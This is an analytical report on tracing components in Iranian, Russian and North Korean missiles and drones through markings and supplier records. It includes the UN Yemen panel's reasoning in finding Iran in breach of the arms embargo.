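Even a date code falsified for ordinary commercial fraud gives a valid earliest date for the weapon's assembly. A dealer who re-marks old chips to sell them as new will choose a recent date, but not a future one, which any buyer would notice. The dealer therefore sells the chip after the printed date, and the weapon is assembled after the sale. This reasoning doesn't cover someone who plants a freshly marked chip in the wreckage, and guarding against that depends on the field record.

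### A brand's home country and the place of manufacture

Even a genuine brand doesn't show where a chip came from. Many chip companies design their products but pay factories in other countries to make them. A chip with an American logo may therefore never have been in the United States.

News reports often confuse where a component's maker is headquartered with where the component came from. The National (2026), reporting on more than 800 missile and drone components bound for the Houthis, wrote that 5 per cent came from Iran and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. The Jerusalem Post quotes CAR as saying that the components had the marks of companies headquartered in at least 16 countries and territories. Iran is one of the 16, so The National counted one country too many, as well as treating a list of company headquarters as a list of suppliers.

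The chip itself sometimes carries a better clue. Microchip prints a country-of-origin code on some products, according to Microchip's *AT93C86A*, and Texas Instruments uses letters for its own plants and those of its subcontractors, such as M for Malacca in Malaysia, T for Taiwan and H for the Philippines. But these letters identify the plant that assembled the chip, which may have received the silicon from a factory in another country. An investigator has to ask the manufacturer where each step took place, or which country the chip left when it was first sold.

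### Reused parts

Spleeters testified that Russia gets its chips through third-country distributors, which investigators can identify. In May 2022 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts, but Hayes found no evidence that directly supports this claim. If the practice were common, tracing would be nearly useless, because the manufacturer's records would lead to an appliance factory and then to a household.

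The date codes also suggest that the chips were not salvaged from other equipment. The Shahed converter had too little time between January and April 2023 to have been used in an appliance first, and a missile builder relying on scrap would be unlikely to get a navigation system full of chips from the previous three years. A chip removed from another board often has old solder on its legs, scratches or signs of a second heating, so it is worth photographing the legs up close as well as taking the usual pictures of the top.

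Parts may also come from older weapons. A factory could put a gyroscope or a complete circuit board from a retired missile into a new one, and its date would be years earlier than those of the other parts. The reused part wouldn't affect the earliest possible assembly date, which depends on the newest part. But it could mislead an investigator, because the sale they trace may have supplied the older weapon, long before the embargo. The best check is to compare several weapons of the same type. If only one has an old unit in that position, the unit was probably reused, whereas old units in all of them would suggest that the builder had a stock.

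### Removed marks

Some people grind off the marks to prevent tracing. CAR's 2025 report *Uncovering links with illicit weapon supplies in the Gulf* covers weapons that authorities in Bahrain seized between 2013 and 2018. It identifies three features that the seizures had in common: the weapons had links to items seized in the Arabian Sea and the Gulf of Aden, they were stored with components and chemicals for homemade bombs, and the marks that would identify individual items had been obliterated in a recurring pattern.

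The removal of marks can therefore itself be evidence. The Atlantic Council's *A Guide to Illicit Iranian Weapon Transfers* (2020) lists obliterated markings among the common characteristics of radio-controlled bombs that Iran supplied, together with a particular brand of heat-shrink wire covering and a pink threaded electrical cord. If several seizures have the same marks missing and the same wire covering and cord, they probably have a common source. Such comparisons can connect seizures, but they can't replace the lost serial number or reveal who sold the original parts.

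Removal of a mark is usually easy to see because the surface is scratched or unnaturally smooth where similar items have a number. On metal, a forensic laboratory can sometimes recover a stamped number by etching the surface with acid, because stamping compresses the metal beneath the number. On a chip, sanding removes the printed code completely. Opening the package may still reveal the designer's name and a model number on the silicon, but the lot and date codes, which are the best way to trace a buyer, are usually lost.

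RUSI's Somerville has also seen components in Russian weapons with their serial numbers or branding removed. Smugglers may have removed them, but some electronics firms also sand the names off chips to stop competitors from copying their designs. An investigator can test this by buying the same module on the open market. If its chips are blank too, the module's manufacturer probably removed the names.

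## Following a part from its manufacturer to the last known buyer

If a part still has a readable lot code or serial number, the investigator can take it to the company named on it. After that, the investigator depends on other people's sales records and their willingness to share them.

### What a trace request contains

CAR sends the manufacturer every marking and photograph it has of the part, along with what its team knows about the weapon and where it was found. Damien Spleeters described the procedure on CAR's behalf to a committee that advises the US government on export rules, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. The manufacturer has 28 days to respond. It needs the photographs as much as the markings because many parts turn out to be counterfeit.

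Besides the buyer's name, the investigator needs to request the number of units in the lot, the number of customers who received them, the shipping dates, and the end user each customer declared. Without the number of customers, the investigator can't tell whether a named buyer was the only candidate or one of fifty.

CAR and the company then agree on how CAR may use the reply. Some companies let CAR pursue a distributor but not name it in public. Spleeters said CAR accepts this because "the last thing we want to do is hurt business". Companies have no duty to answer, so CAR would probably learn less if it refused such terms. As a result, readers of the published traces find labels such as "European company A" and "Wholesaler B" and can't look up either company. CAR does keep the underlying emails and documents in encrypted form, so a licensing authority or prosecutor could ask to see them.

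When the manufacturer names a buyer, CAR writes to that buyer, and so on down the chain. Answers are harder to get from later buyers. A manufacturer that sold openly to a distributor has little to hide, but a trader who diverted the part has good reason to ignore the letter, which also warns him that the part is being traced.

Evidence about a buyer can disappear once an inquiry begins. This may have happened in 2019, when the UN panel on Yemen was investigating an attempt to ship 60 Japanese servo actuators, small motors that move a drone's control surfaces, to a buyer in Sana'a. The panel's report for that year, *Informe final del Grupo de Expertos sobre el Yemen* (Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, 2020), notes that a company at the buyer's address had advertised drone parts on a website, which seemed to go offline after the panel began its inquiries. An investigator should therefore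 save a buyer's website, company registration and any available shipping records before writing to the buyer.

The process is slow even when everyone cooperates. A chain of four companies takes 112 days if each uses its full 28 days to reply, not counting the time CAR needs to check each answer and write the next request.

### How many requests get a reply

Between February 2022 and April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests about items from Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones in Ukraine. CAR's joint paper with Hayes gives no number of replies. The closest published figures are from February 2024, when Spleeters told the US Senate that CAR had received more than 350 responses to more than a thousand requests. That response rate, roughly 35 per cent, is a little below the 40 per cent in CAR's review of its requests from 2015 to 2019. The final rate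 was probably somewhat higher, since some companies would still have been within their 28 days to reply.

The UN panel on Yemen received replies to a larger share of its letters. It sent 143 official letters in 2019, 103 to states and 40 to companies, individuals and other bodies. By 27 January 2020, about 60 per cent had been answered and 57 had not. The letters also covered the panel's investigations into finance and violations of the laws of war, so this is not the reply rate for trace requests alone.

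The panel later withdrew that version of its report and reissued it with an updated letter count. One of its letters had never reached the state concerned, according to the correction notice to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020). A single letter hardly changes the rate, but the mistake shows why investigators should get proof that a request arrived before treating silence as a sign of guilt.

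Some replies also contain little that an investigator can use. The EU company that CAR asked about a signal relay from a North Korean missile described its efforts to comply with sanctions, then listed four obstacles to controlling where its products go:

- Customers in many civil industries build the relay into larger systems, and it has many uses.
- The company sells through several distribution partners, whose supply chains spread widely.
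- It mass-produces the relays without serial numbers.
- Manufacturers and exporters can't keep track of later sales, including those online, or control them.

The company could put a serial number on each relay, at a cost, as some chipmakers do for carmakers. But this would help only if each distributor also recorded which numbers it sold to whom. If a distributor's invoice lists only "500 relays", an investigator could trace a numbered relay no further than one with a lot code.

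### Where the trail stops

The last known custodian of an item is the last holder that investigators can identify from records or replies to their inquiries. This is often just the last company that kept records or the first that didn't answer, so it isn't necessarily the culprit.

The UN panel's inquiries about a delta-wing drone, used in attacks on Saudi Arabia in 2019, show how differently traces of parts from one type of weapon can go:

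| Part and country of manufacturer | What the panel learned about the sale | Where the trace stood |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition coils, Sweden | 180 units with matching batch numbers went to one firm in India in 2016 | No reply yet from the firm |
| Fuel pressure regulators, Italy | 100 units with matching batch numbers went to one firm in Britain in February 2018 | No reply yet from the firm |
| Carburettors, Ireland | The manufacturer made 500 units in 2011 and sold them in small lots | Resellers across Europe and the United States |
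| Flow monitors, Japan | Units with matching serial numbers went to Hong Kong in July 2017; another had gone to Singapore | Companies in Shenzhen and Malaysia |

The panel also updated this table when it reissued the report. These four entries probably stayed the same, because the correction concerned a letter to a state, and the only pending reply from a state in the original table was about a South Korean servo.

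The number of customers matters more for tracing than the number of units. The Swedish and Italian batches each led the panel to one company it could write to, although either company could have resold the parts innocently. The Irish carburettors were sold through many aftermarket resellers. The panel could in principle have written to all of them, but small resellers seldom record a carburettor's batch number, and the parts had been on the market for up to eight years.

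A serial number can lead an investigator to one customer even from a fragment. In the debris of cruise missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, the panel found four original parts from Czech turbojets, each with its own number, and matched them to three engines made in 2010. All three had gone to a Hong Kong company that bought 75 engines of this type in total. The panel asked China what had happened to the engines, but had not received an answer by the time it reported.

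Even a firm identification may lead to a company that exists only on paper. The US Navy seized "358" anti-aircraft missiles with Dutch engines from smugglers' boats in November 2019 and February 2020. Iran Watch's *British Navy's Missile Seizure Implicates More Than Just Iran* reports that the UN panel used the engines' serial numbers to trace them to two Hong Kong companies with the same owner. Janes (2021) reports that the engines had left the Netherlands in 2017 and 2019 under a licence that forbade re-export. China told the panel that the company named on the imports had ceased to exist in 2014.

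If Beijing was right, someone ordered engines in the name of a company that had been defunct for at least three years. The serial numbers prove where the engines went first, and under the licence the onward shipment was clearly a diversion. But the trace doesn't identify who collected them.

Hong Kong makes this easy because, as CAR points out, a company there doesn't need a physical office and its real owner doesn't have to be a resident. Many of the supply chains that CAR has investigated since 2022 started in or passed through Hong Kong or mainland China, partly because China has a large share of the electronics trade, so an address in Hong Kong is weak evidence against a buyer. CAR found no evidence that the authorities knew of the sales in these cases or took part in them.

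When a buyer won't answer, investigators can sometimes use shipping papers to trace a part further. The UN panel obtained a packing list and an air waybill for German drone engines that left Germany in July 2015. The papers showed that the engines were re-exported from Greece to a logistics company in Iran, which received them for another firm in Tehran. The German manufacturer's own packing list included the engine number, so the panel could connect the engine in the wreckage to the shipment.

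In another case, Yemeni forces seized almost three tonnes of drone parts in the province of Al-Jawf in January 2019. The shipping label was still on the packaging, and the panel used it to trace the goods to a trading company in Guangzhou. They had gone by truck to Hong Kong and by air through Bangkok to Muscat, where someone collected them on 2 December 2018. The panel asked Oman who had collected them but got no answer. It had reconstructed the whole commercial journey without lot codes, but could not trace how the parts got from Muscat to Yemen over the following month.

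### European parts in North Korean missiles

When CAR published its list of foreign components in the Kharkiv missile, experts thought the parts could help uncover illicit procurement networks, according to Reuters' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks* (2024). The best published test of this idea involves two components from the navigation units of three other North Korean missiles, one of which CAR documented in March 2024 and the other two in September.

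A company in the EU had made both components and worked with CAR to trace them. The trace established that the company had legally exported them in several consignments to a distributor in Hong Kong. It made one in November 2017 and shipped it in December, and made the other in March 2021 and shipped it in April. CAR mapped the trade onward through a Hong Kong logistics provider to three wholesalers in China, whom the records listed as end users.

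A wholesaler is a strange end user, since it resells what it buys. Whoever accepted that description learned nothing about what the components were for. A compliance officer who sees a wholesaler listed as the end user should ask who its customer is.

CAR found reasons to look more closely at two wholesalers. Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows for business between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited the company in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was a customer for the components that CAR documented in both March and September.

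The evidence about Wholesaler A shows that it had the contacts to sell to North Korea, but not that it sold these parts. Wholesaler B's repeated appearance is more closely tied to the missiles. How much it proves depends on how many customers the distributor had for these components, a number CAR has not published. With only three customers, the same name would often come up twice by chance, so a repeat would be much more suspicious if there were three hundred.

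No published evidence traces a component from a wholesaler into North Korea. CAR's map shows the February 11 plant after the wholesalers because the components ended up in missiles of the type the plant reportedly assembles. The inference about where the parts went is sound, but it leaves out an unknown number of sales in between. For the component from 2017, those sales could have happened at any time over more than six years.

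Both components left the factory long after the UN first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, so whoever supplied them for its missiles did so while the sanctions were in force. The European company's sale to Hong Kong was nonetheless lawful. The trace is fairly complete for electronics, but it ends with three candidates.

### A Japanese part in drones from two wars

The batch of Japanese parts found in both a Shahed-136 in Ukraine and the delta-wing drones used against Saudi Arabia went to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The paperwork listed an electronics firm in China as the end user, though CAR calls it the "purported" end user.

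CAR doesn't name the component, but it is probably the flow monitor in the UN panel's table. Both accounts describe a Japanese part, found in the same type of drone, that went to a company in Hong Kong in 2017 and was then meant for, or sent to, a company in mainland China. According to the panel, OVAL Corporation made the part and the mainland company was in Shenzhen.

Parts from one batch are unlikely to have reached two unrelated drone builders and then turned up in two different wars by chance. Either one builder made both drones from its stock, or one supplier served both builders. The drones' shared design makes a single builder, or at least a single programme, more likely.

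The find is much weaker evidence of supply during the war in Ukraine. A builder that bought a box of flow monitors in 2017 could still have been using them five years later, so the trace doesn't show that the Hong Kong company was selling to anyone in 2022 or 2023. The voltage converter made in January 2023 is far better evidence of current supply, although nobody has published the name of its buyer. An investigator trying to close a supply line should trace the newest parts first, even if an older part has better records.

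The UN panel's table also lists a flow monitor of the same model that went to a company in Singapore, apparently in 2013, and from there to Malaysia. So the drones' builder or its suppliers seem to have had more than one source. If the panel had traced only the units from 2017, the Hong Kong company would have looked like the only supplier.

### Combining lot codes

If several parts come from the same weapon, the investigator can compare the buyer lists for their lots and look for names that appear on more than one. CAR does this on a large scale, comparing replies from different manufacturers to find companies that appear in several supply chains.

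A name shared between buyer lists proves more when we would expect fewer shared names by chance. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 traders deal in the kinds of chips found in a missile, and the investigator has complete buyer lists for three lots, which reached 40, 30 and 25 traders.

If each lot reached its traders at random, every trader on the second list would have a 40 in 2,000 chance of also being on the first. The expected number of names on both lists is therefore:

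40 × 30 / 2,000 = 0.6

One match between two lists is thus unremarkable. It would happen by chance a little under half the time. For all three lists, the expected number is:

40 × 30 × 25 / 2,000² = 0.0075

A name would appear on all three lists by chance in fewer than one in 130 such investigations. Three lot codes, each nearly useless alone, would then seem to identify a trader about as well as a serial number.

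Real lots don't reach traders at random, though. A few large distributors buy from almost every manufacturer and almost every lot, so they will appear on all three lists whether or not they had anything to do with the missile. The general formula adds up, over every trader *i*, the chances that the trader appears on each list:

expected shared names = Σ *p*ᵢ₁ × *p*ᵢ₂ × *p*ᵢ₃

The figure of 0.0075 comes from giving all 2,000 traders the same chances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five of the 2,000 are large distributors and each buys from nine in ten lots. Even if no one has diverted anything, the expected number of large distributors on all three lists is 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.6, which is nearly 500 times the earlier figure.

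Among the other 1,995 traders, we would still expect only about 0.005 to appear on all three lists by chance. So a small trader on all three deserves a close look, but we should expect to find a giant distributor there. The best check is to ask for the buyers of comparable lots that have not turned up in weapons. If a distributor appears on those lists just as often, its presence on the missile lists means very little.

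Even a small trader may have an innocent explanation. The calculation assumes that the lots were sold independently, but customers often buy chips in sets. A navigation board needs a processor, a memory chip and a voltage regulator, and a company making them for fishing boats might well buy the same three models as a missile factory. The investigator should therefore prefer combinations of parts that few civil products use.

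Incomplete replies cause the opposite problem. If each manufacturer independently answers 40 per cent of the time, an investigator will hear back on all three lots only about 6 per cent of the time. A counterfeiter may also have copied a genuine lot code onto one of the chips, in which case the real manufacturer's customers for that lot are irrelevant.

Finding different buyers in two traces does not clear any of them either. The "358" missiles contained motion sensors that another Dutch manufacturer had exported to a company in China in 2015 and 2016. According to Janes, this company was not among those that had bought the engines. Whoever supplied the missile's builder may have used different buyers for different parts, or both supply chains may have later passed through the same trader, which neither trace reached.

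### Large distributors

Many of CAR's investigations, which covered hundreds of supply chains and parts from different manufacturers, led to a handful of large distributors. CAR concludes that diversion usually happens after parts leave the manufacturer, often at distributors, and that distributors share the responsibility for preventing it.

The finding alone doesn't show that these distributors are careless or dishonest. They sell so many parts that they would come up repeatedly even if their customers diverted parts no more often than anyone else's. To show that one distributor's parts are diverted unusually often, an investigator would need to compare the number diverted with the distributor's total sales of those parts, and those sales figures are commercial secrets.

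If parts from hundreds of supply chains pass through a few warehouses, better checks there could stop a lot of diversion, whoever is to blame. A government could start by asking the companies that run them to record the lot codes in each sale. A distributor that buys a lot of 10,000 chips and sells it to 200 customers knows who its customers are, but it can't tell which 200 received chips from that lot unless it records the lot used for each order.

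In some ways, distributors also find it harder than manufacturers to spot suspicious purchases. Hayes observes that the original manufacturer often has information that would expose such a purchase, including what the product can be used for, and that distributors typically lack it. But the distributor knows the customer, so a proper check would need information from both.

After the large distributors, a part usually passes through smaller traders and online shops. According to CAR, most of the intermediaries it has investigated have no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities and just want to make money. An investigator who looks only for secret state fronts will therefore miss most of these intermediaries.

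### Prosecutions and sanctions listings

CAR's joint paper with Hayes reports no prosecution in either traced case. The Hong Kong company that bought the Japanese parts was not under sanctions in 2017. It has since come under multilateral sanctions, but CAR doesn't say whether its trace contributed to them. The paper mentions no sanctions on the Hong Kong distributor or the Chinese wholesalers in the North Korean case. CAR withholds their names, so an outsider can't search the sanctions lists for them.

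The law partly explains why a successful trace may lead to neither. Manufacturers and governments have often told CAR that no export control applied to a part at the time of sale. If the first sale was lawful and the buyer was not under sanctions, a prosecutor has to look for the offence further down the chain, where the records are worst.

Sanctioning a company takes less proof than convicting someone of a crime, but the effect may not last because a trader can cheaply register another company. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in February 2026, researchers at the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, an advocacy group, found traders in Hong Kong and mainland China whom no government had sanctioned supplying European parts for Russia's war. The Kyiv Independent describes a similar route for an Austrian motion sensor, which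 was bought by a Hong Kong company and later found in a Russian Geran-2 drone.

An American case over Iranian drones, which has no known connection to either of CAR's traces, shows what prosecutors look for. The US Department of Justice's *Iranian company and two Iranian nationals charged* describes documents indicating that the two accused bought servo motors for delivery to Iran, including a motor of a kind found in the Mohajer-6 drone. One of the accused also told suppliers in China by email that he was buying parts for drones to be shipped to Iran. Prosecutors also allege that the two used at least three shell companies to launder the money.

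An email like that shows what the buyer knew, which no marking on a motor can do. A trace can still help prosecutors find such emails, because it gives them the name of a company and the month of a sale. They can then use a court order to get the company's messages and bank records.

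## How the UN panel on Yemen reached a finding against Iran

In January 2018 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen found Iran in breach of an arms embargo, although it did not know who had shipped the weapons and could not use a court order to get a trader's messages. It argued mainly from how the missiles were built, where some parts of the Houthis' weapons came from, and what Iran had not told it.

### The embargo and the panel's rules of evidence

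The Security Council imposed the embargo on 14 April 2015, in paragraph 14 of resolution 2216. The embargo is "targeted": it bans supplies to listed people and forces acting for them, but not to Yemen as a whole. The list includes the Houthi leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi, and the former president Ali Abdullah Saleh, whose forces fought alongside the Houthis until December 2017. States must take "the necessary measures to prevent" any direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer of military equipment to these forces. A state can therefore breach paragraph 14 by sending weapons itself or by failing to take the measures necessary to stop someone else from sending them.

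A working group of the UN Security Council recommended methods for panels in a 2006 document, S/2006/997. The Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only took note of them "with interest", but the Yemen panel adopted them as its rules. The panel committed to being open about its sources, relying on documents, corroborating claims with independent sources that others could verify, and letting those it accused reply. It used social media material only when several independent or technical sources supported it. If the panel's five experts disagreed about a text, four had to support it.

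The panel did not adopt one clear standard of proof. It based its findings in general on "a balance of verifiable evidence". For violations of the laws of war, it named two standards in consecutive sentences, "reasonable grounds to believe" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", which a court would treat as very different tests. For the arms findings, the panel's confidence in each step is a more useful guide, since it distinguished between what was "almost certain", "highly probable" and merely possible.

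The rules stopped the panel from making some findings. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had captured a boat loaded with explosives and shared information about it with the United States and a private weapons investigator. The panel saw pictures and other people's analysis but didn't get proper access to the boat, so it made no finding about where the boat came from. It did find that the UAE had breached its duties to give the panel access and report the seizure.

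The panel had also held back from a conclusion a year earlier about anti-tank missiles that looked like Iran's Dehleyvah, because it had too little published information to compare them with. By 2018 it could distinguish them from the similar Russian Kornet partly by their marks. The Iranian launch tubes had the words "LOT" and "DATE" in block letters, while the Russian ones had stencilled numbers.

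### From debris in Riyadh to a finding of non-compliance

The main case concerned a ballistic missile the Houthis call the Borkan-2H. They fired one towards Riyadh on 4 November 2017, and remnants landed inside the perimeter of the city's international airport. Between 17 and 21 November, the panel visited two Saudi military bases to inspect debris from four attacks, and went to four places where pieces of the 4 November missile had landed. It returned in late December after another attack, but had not yet identified any debris from the missile used in that attack.

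Saudi Arabia was at war with the Houthis, and its officials had recovered almost all the debris. The panel checked part of their account by plotting the four impact points and extending the missile's track back into Yemen. The track passed through the launch position that Saudi Arabia had reported. The panel could not verify the other missiles' tracks this way.

The panel then compared the missiles' ranges with those of the weapons Yemen was known to have. Before the war, Yemen had Scuds, a family of Soviet-designed missiles that North Korea also makes. Two of the army's missile brigades sided with the Houthis in 2015. The longest-range type, the Scud-C, could fly about 600 km. In its main report, the panel put the distances of the four long-range attacks of 2017 at 900 to 1,043 km.

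Those figures are uncertain because the sources disagree. Data from the Patriot air defence system gave 1,043 km for the 4 November missile, but an early-warning system placed its launch further north, which would make the range 937 km. For the missile fired on 19 May, the main report gives 965 km and an annex gives 838 km. Even 838 km is well beyond the range of a standard Scud-C, so the discrepancies don't undermine the argument.

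The panel accepted that Houthi engineers could extend a Scud's range a little. It judged that a missile that flew 668 km and hit the Ta'if area on 26 July was a modified Scud-C. Its builders had replaced the usual steel air bottles, which pressurise the fuel system, with lighter ones. But the panel concluded that nobody could save enough weight, or add enough power, to make a Scud-C fly 1,000 km.

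The remains of the long-range missiles also had a different layout. They closely resembled the Qiam-1, an Iranian missile descended from the Scud:

| Feature | Scud-C type | Iran's Qiam-1 | Borkan-2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front tank | Fuel | Oxidiser, which lets the fuel burn | Oxidiser |
| Valves on the tanks | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Tail fins | Yes | No | No |
| Body | Steel | Steel | Aluminium alloy |
| Usual or observed range | About 600 km | 750 to 800 km | 900 to over 1,000 km |

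The aluminium body means the Borkan-2H was not a standard Qiam-1. The panel inferred that the Qiam-1's makers had designed a lighter version to fly further. They had probably reduced the warhead too. The panel estimated from the size of the crater at the airport that the explosive charge weighed about 45 kg, whereas the Qiam-1's whole warhead reportedly weighs 750 kg.

Marks on a few parts supported the link to Iran. Three housings for the steering vanes had a cast logo very similar to that of Shahid Bagheri Industries, and a circuit board had the mark "SHIG 6081", which the panel interpreted as standing for the Shahid Hemat Industrial Group. Both groups belong to Iran's state aerospace organisation.

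The panel concluded from the welds that the missiles had reached Yemen in sections, which the Houthis then welded together. The welds within each section were of factory quality, but those joining the sections were crude, and someone had painted over them with a brush. A crate for the longest section would be about 4 metres long, compared with 12 metres for a whole missile, so it would be much easier to smuggle. The panel thought the Houthis could assemble these sections but almost certainly could not design and build a new type of missile.

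It still had to show that the sections arrived after 14 April 2015. No mark on the debris could do this. One guidance component was stamped "2009", which the panel thought was probably its year of manufacture, so the panel considered each earlier period in which the missiles could have come:

- **Before February 2012.** Saleh was president, and his relations with Iran were too poor for Tehran to give him a missile that had entered its own service only in 2010.
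- **From February 2012 to January 2015.** The panel found no evidence of such a delivery under Saleh's successor, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi.
- **From 20 January to 26 March 2015.** The Houthis controlled the capital and Saudi-led air strikes had not begun, so this was the best opportunity. But whoever sent the missiles could have sent them whole, and the Houthis would probably have fired them back when the bombing started. The panel dated their first possible use to October 2016 or February 2017.

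The panel concluded that the sections had "almost certainly" arrived in violation of the embargo. This conclusion is the weakest step in its argument because it relies on guesses about how the Houthis would have behaved. They might have kept the missiles in reserve or needed more than a year to learn to assemble them.

The panel also admitted that it had no evidence of who the supplier was or of any middleman. It still found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had given no information about any change of custody of the components. The panel wrote that Iran had "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" the supply.

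With this wording, the panel did not need to name the shipper. Whether Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent the missiles or a factory manager sold them to a smuggler, Iranian missile parts left the country and reached the Houthis, and Iran did not stop them. The finding would be undermined if Iran had lawfully transferred the parts to another state before 2015 and that state had passed them on. Iran was best placed to know about such a transfer, so the panel asked Iran and counted the lack of an answer against it.

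This reasoning has two problems. A government may refuse to discuss its missile programme for reasons unrelated to Yemen. A state can also take every reasonable precaution and still lose goods to a smuggler, so the loss alone doesn't prove that it failed to take the necessary measures. The panel offered no evidence about Iran's precautions. This omission matters little for four-metre sections of a ballistic missile, which a state is expected to guard closely, but it would matter a great deal for an ordinary electronic part.

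Iran initially had little time to reply. The panel told it of the missile finding on 15 December 2017 and gave its report to the sanctions committee 25 days later. Panel members then visited Iran from 15 to 17 January 2018, and the version published at the end of that month included Iran's response.

### What the serial numbers contributed

Serial numbers contributed almost nothing to the missile finding. The missile that hit the Ta'if area contained light air bottles made by Mine Safety Appliances, an American company, which told the panel it could not trace them because it mass-produced them without serial numbers. That missile was a modified Scud-C, so even a successful trace would have shown only where the parts for the modification came from. The Borkan-2H had bottles of the same size, shape and material, so investigators can't use the bottles to tell the two missiles apart.

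The numbers were more useful for the Qasef-1, a drone that the panel found virtually identical to Iran's Ababil-T. UAE forces recovered one numbered 22-122-39 after it crashed at Aden airport on 16 November 2016. Eleven days later, forces at a checkpoint near Ma'rib, east of the capital, found parts for at least six more drones in a truck registered in Dubai. Three of these drones were numbered 22-122-33, 22-122-34 and 22-122-38.

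The drones in the truck appear from their numbers to come from the same production run as one already in use, which helps to show that they were meant for the Houthis. The date of the seizure is also good evidence that the parts arrived after the embargo took effect, unless the truck was moving older stock around Yemen. An investigator should still check the photographs before relying on any one number, because the panel wrote the number of another crashed Qasef-1 as 22-1728 in one annex and 22-17-28 in another.

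Tracing the parts inside the drones gave mixed results:

| Part and manufacturer | Serial number listed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servo motor, Hitec | None | Supplied to Tehran Hobby, in Iran, in mid-2015 |
| Voltage converter, Minmax | None | Supplied to Arman Optimized Systems, in Iran, after August 2015 |
| Satellite compass, NAVIS Ukraine | 58013428 | Supplied in 2009 to an Indian firm, which denied receiving that unit |
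| Petrol engine, marked as a DLE-111 | None | The Chinese manufacturer said it was a counterfeit |

The servo and the converter support the panel's case on timing. If they reached Iran after the embargo began, the drones containing them must also have left Iran after it began. But the panel listed no serial number or lot code for either part, so we can't tell whether the manufacturers identified these exact parts or only named an Iranian customer for the same model. If they only named a customer, the drones might contain older parts. The one part in the table with its own number led to a dispute between the seller and the supposed buyer.

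The panel also saw the converter's route as a sign of a deliberate attempt to disguise its destination. Arman had at first paid from an Iranian bank and received the goods directly, but from August 2015 it asked for delivery to a logistics company in Hong Kong, and payment came from a bank there. The panel's interpretation is plausible, although financial sanctions also gave ordinary Iranian importers a reason to pay through other countries.

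The panel's full list of gyroscope numbers also weakens the match between the gyroscopes found in Yemen and Iraq. Their numbers were only 83 apart, but the seven numbers from Yemen ranged from 1233 to 2218. If the numbers in one group's drones varied that widely, a gap of 83 is weak evidence that two units came from the same purchase. Repeated purchases from one source would explain the pattern as well as a single purchase would.

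A separate seizure shows more clearly how a number can help date a shipment. In January 2017 UAE forces near Ma'rib captured industrial equipment, including two tanks almost identical to those used to store Scud oxidiser. A hydraulic unit in the consignment, numbered 0729212, had gone from a Turkish manufacturer to an Iranian company in May 2015. If the panel matched the right unit, the consignment could not have left Iran until after the embargo began. Other parts were made in Iran, and ABB said that a motor marked with its name was a fake.

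The equipment's purpose is less certain than its origin. Most of it was standard for a chemical or food factory. The panel concluded from the resemblance of the tanks and from improvised pipe fittings that the Houthis could use it to process missile oxidiser.

The panel considered military drones to be "military equipment" under the embargo, but it recommended that the Council clarify that components for making such equipment could also be covered. Without that clarification, an investigator who traced a servo from Tehran to Yemen would still have to argue that the embargo covered it.

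### Iran's denial and the rival explanations

Iran told the panel that the missiles were a local upgrade of Yemen's pre-war Scuds, according to The Jordan Times' *UN panel finds further evidence of Iran link to Yemen missiles* (2018). Shephard Media's *Russia dismisses evidence of Iran-made missiles to Yemen* reports that Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, also rejected the case, saying it was unclear whether the weapons were Iranian and whether they had arrived before the embargo. He added that many countries had competed to supply Yemen under Saleh.

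The best check on these explanations is a second examination by the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. It covered two of the missiles that the panel had inspected and three more, fired in December 2017 and January 2018. The Secretary-General published the results in June 2018 in the report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*.

Manufacturers told the Secretariat that most of the guidance components they identified dated from 2002 to 2010. North Korea reportedly made its last delivery of Scuds to Yemen in late 2002, so these parts were too new for unaltered missiles from Yemen's old stockpile. But the panel had described Yemen as buying 90 North Korean missiles "during the first decade of the 2000s", so if some arrived after 2002, the component dates prove less. The layout of the tanks and valves is better evidence because it doesn't match the Scud types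 in Yemen's stocks, regardless of when they arrived.

The Houthis certainly modified some missiles, and one of their leaders told French television in March 2018 that they were developing and making their own from Soviet and North Korean models. But turning a Scud-C into a Borkan-2H would have amounted to building a new missile. They would have had to replace the steel body with aluminium, swap the tanks, fit five extra valves and remove the fins. The United Nations Secretariat looked for signs that someone had removed fins after the missiles left the factory and found none.

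Local modification also does not explain the Iranian parts. The Secretariat found the letters "S.B.I" beside the Shahid Bagheri logo, and yellow labels reading "quality assurance" in Farsi on steering parts. Even if a Houthi workshop built the missile bodies, someone still brought these parts from Iran.

**Supply by others.** The Jordan Times reports that the panel's inspections later in 2018 found Japanese power converters and components with Cyrillic markings. A missile factory can buy such parts from abroad, so they are poor evidence that Russia or Japan supplied the missiles. The Qiam-1 was the only Scud variant the Secretariat knew of with nine valves and no fins. Another country could have copied that design, but it would be harder to explain why it also used parts with Iranian factory marks. The panel couldn't rule out a middleman, but a sale through one would not clear Iran, because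 the embargo also covers indirect supply.

Saudi Arabia could in theory have planted or altered debris. The Secretariat guarded against this by comparing the debris with photographs and videos showing it where it fell, visiting impact sites around Riyadh and, where possible, checking the missiles' features against launch videos released by the Houthis. Whole missiles, like the Kharkiv wreckage, would also have been very hard to fake.

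Nebenzia's question about timing is the hardest to answer. The evidence makes it very likely that the missiles were of Iranian origin, but it is much less conclusive about when they reached Yemen.

### Why the Secretary-General stopped short

The Secretary-General reported that the five missiles shared key design features with an Iranian type and contained parts made in Iran. But the Secretariat had been unable to determine when the missiles, their parts or the technology left Iran. RFE/RL's *UN Determines Iran Made Missile Parts Fired At Saudis From Yemen* called such findings "less conclusive" than the panel's.

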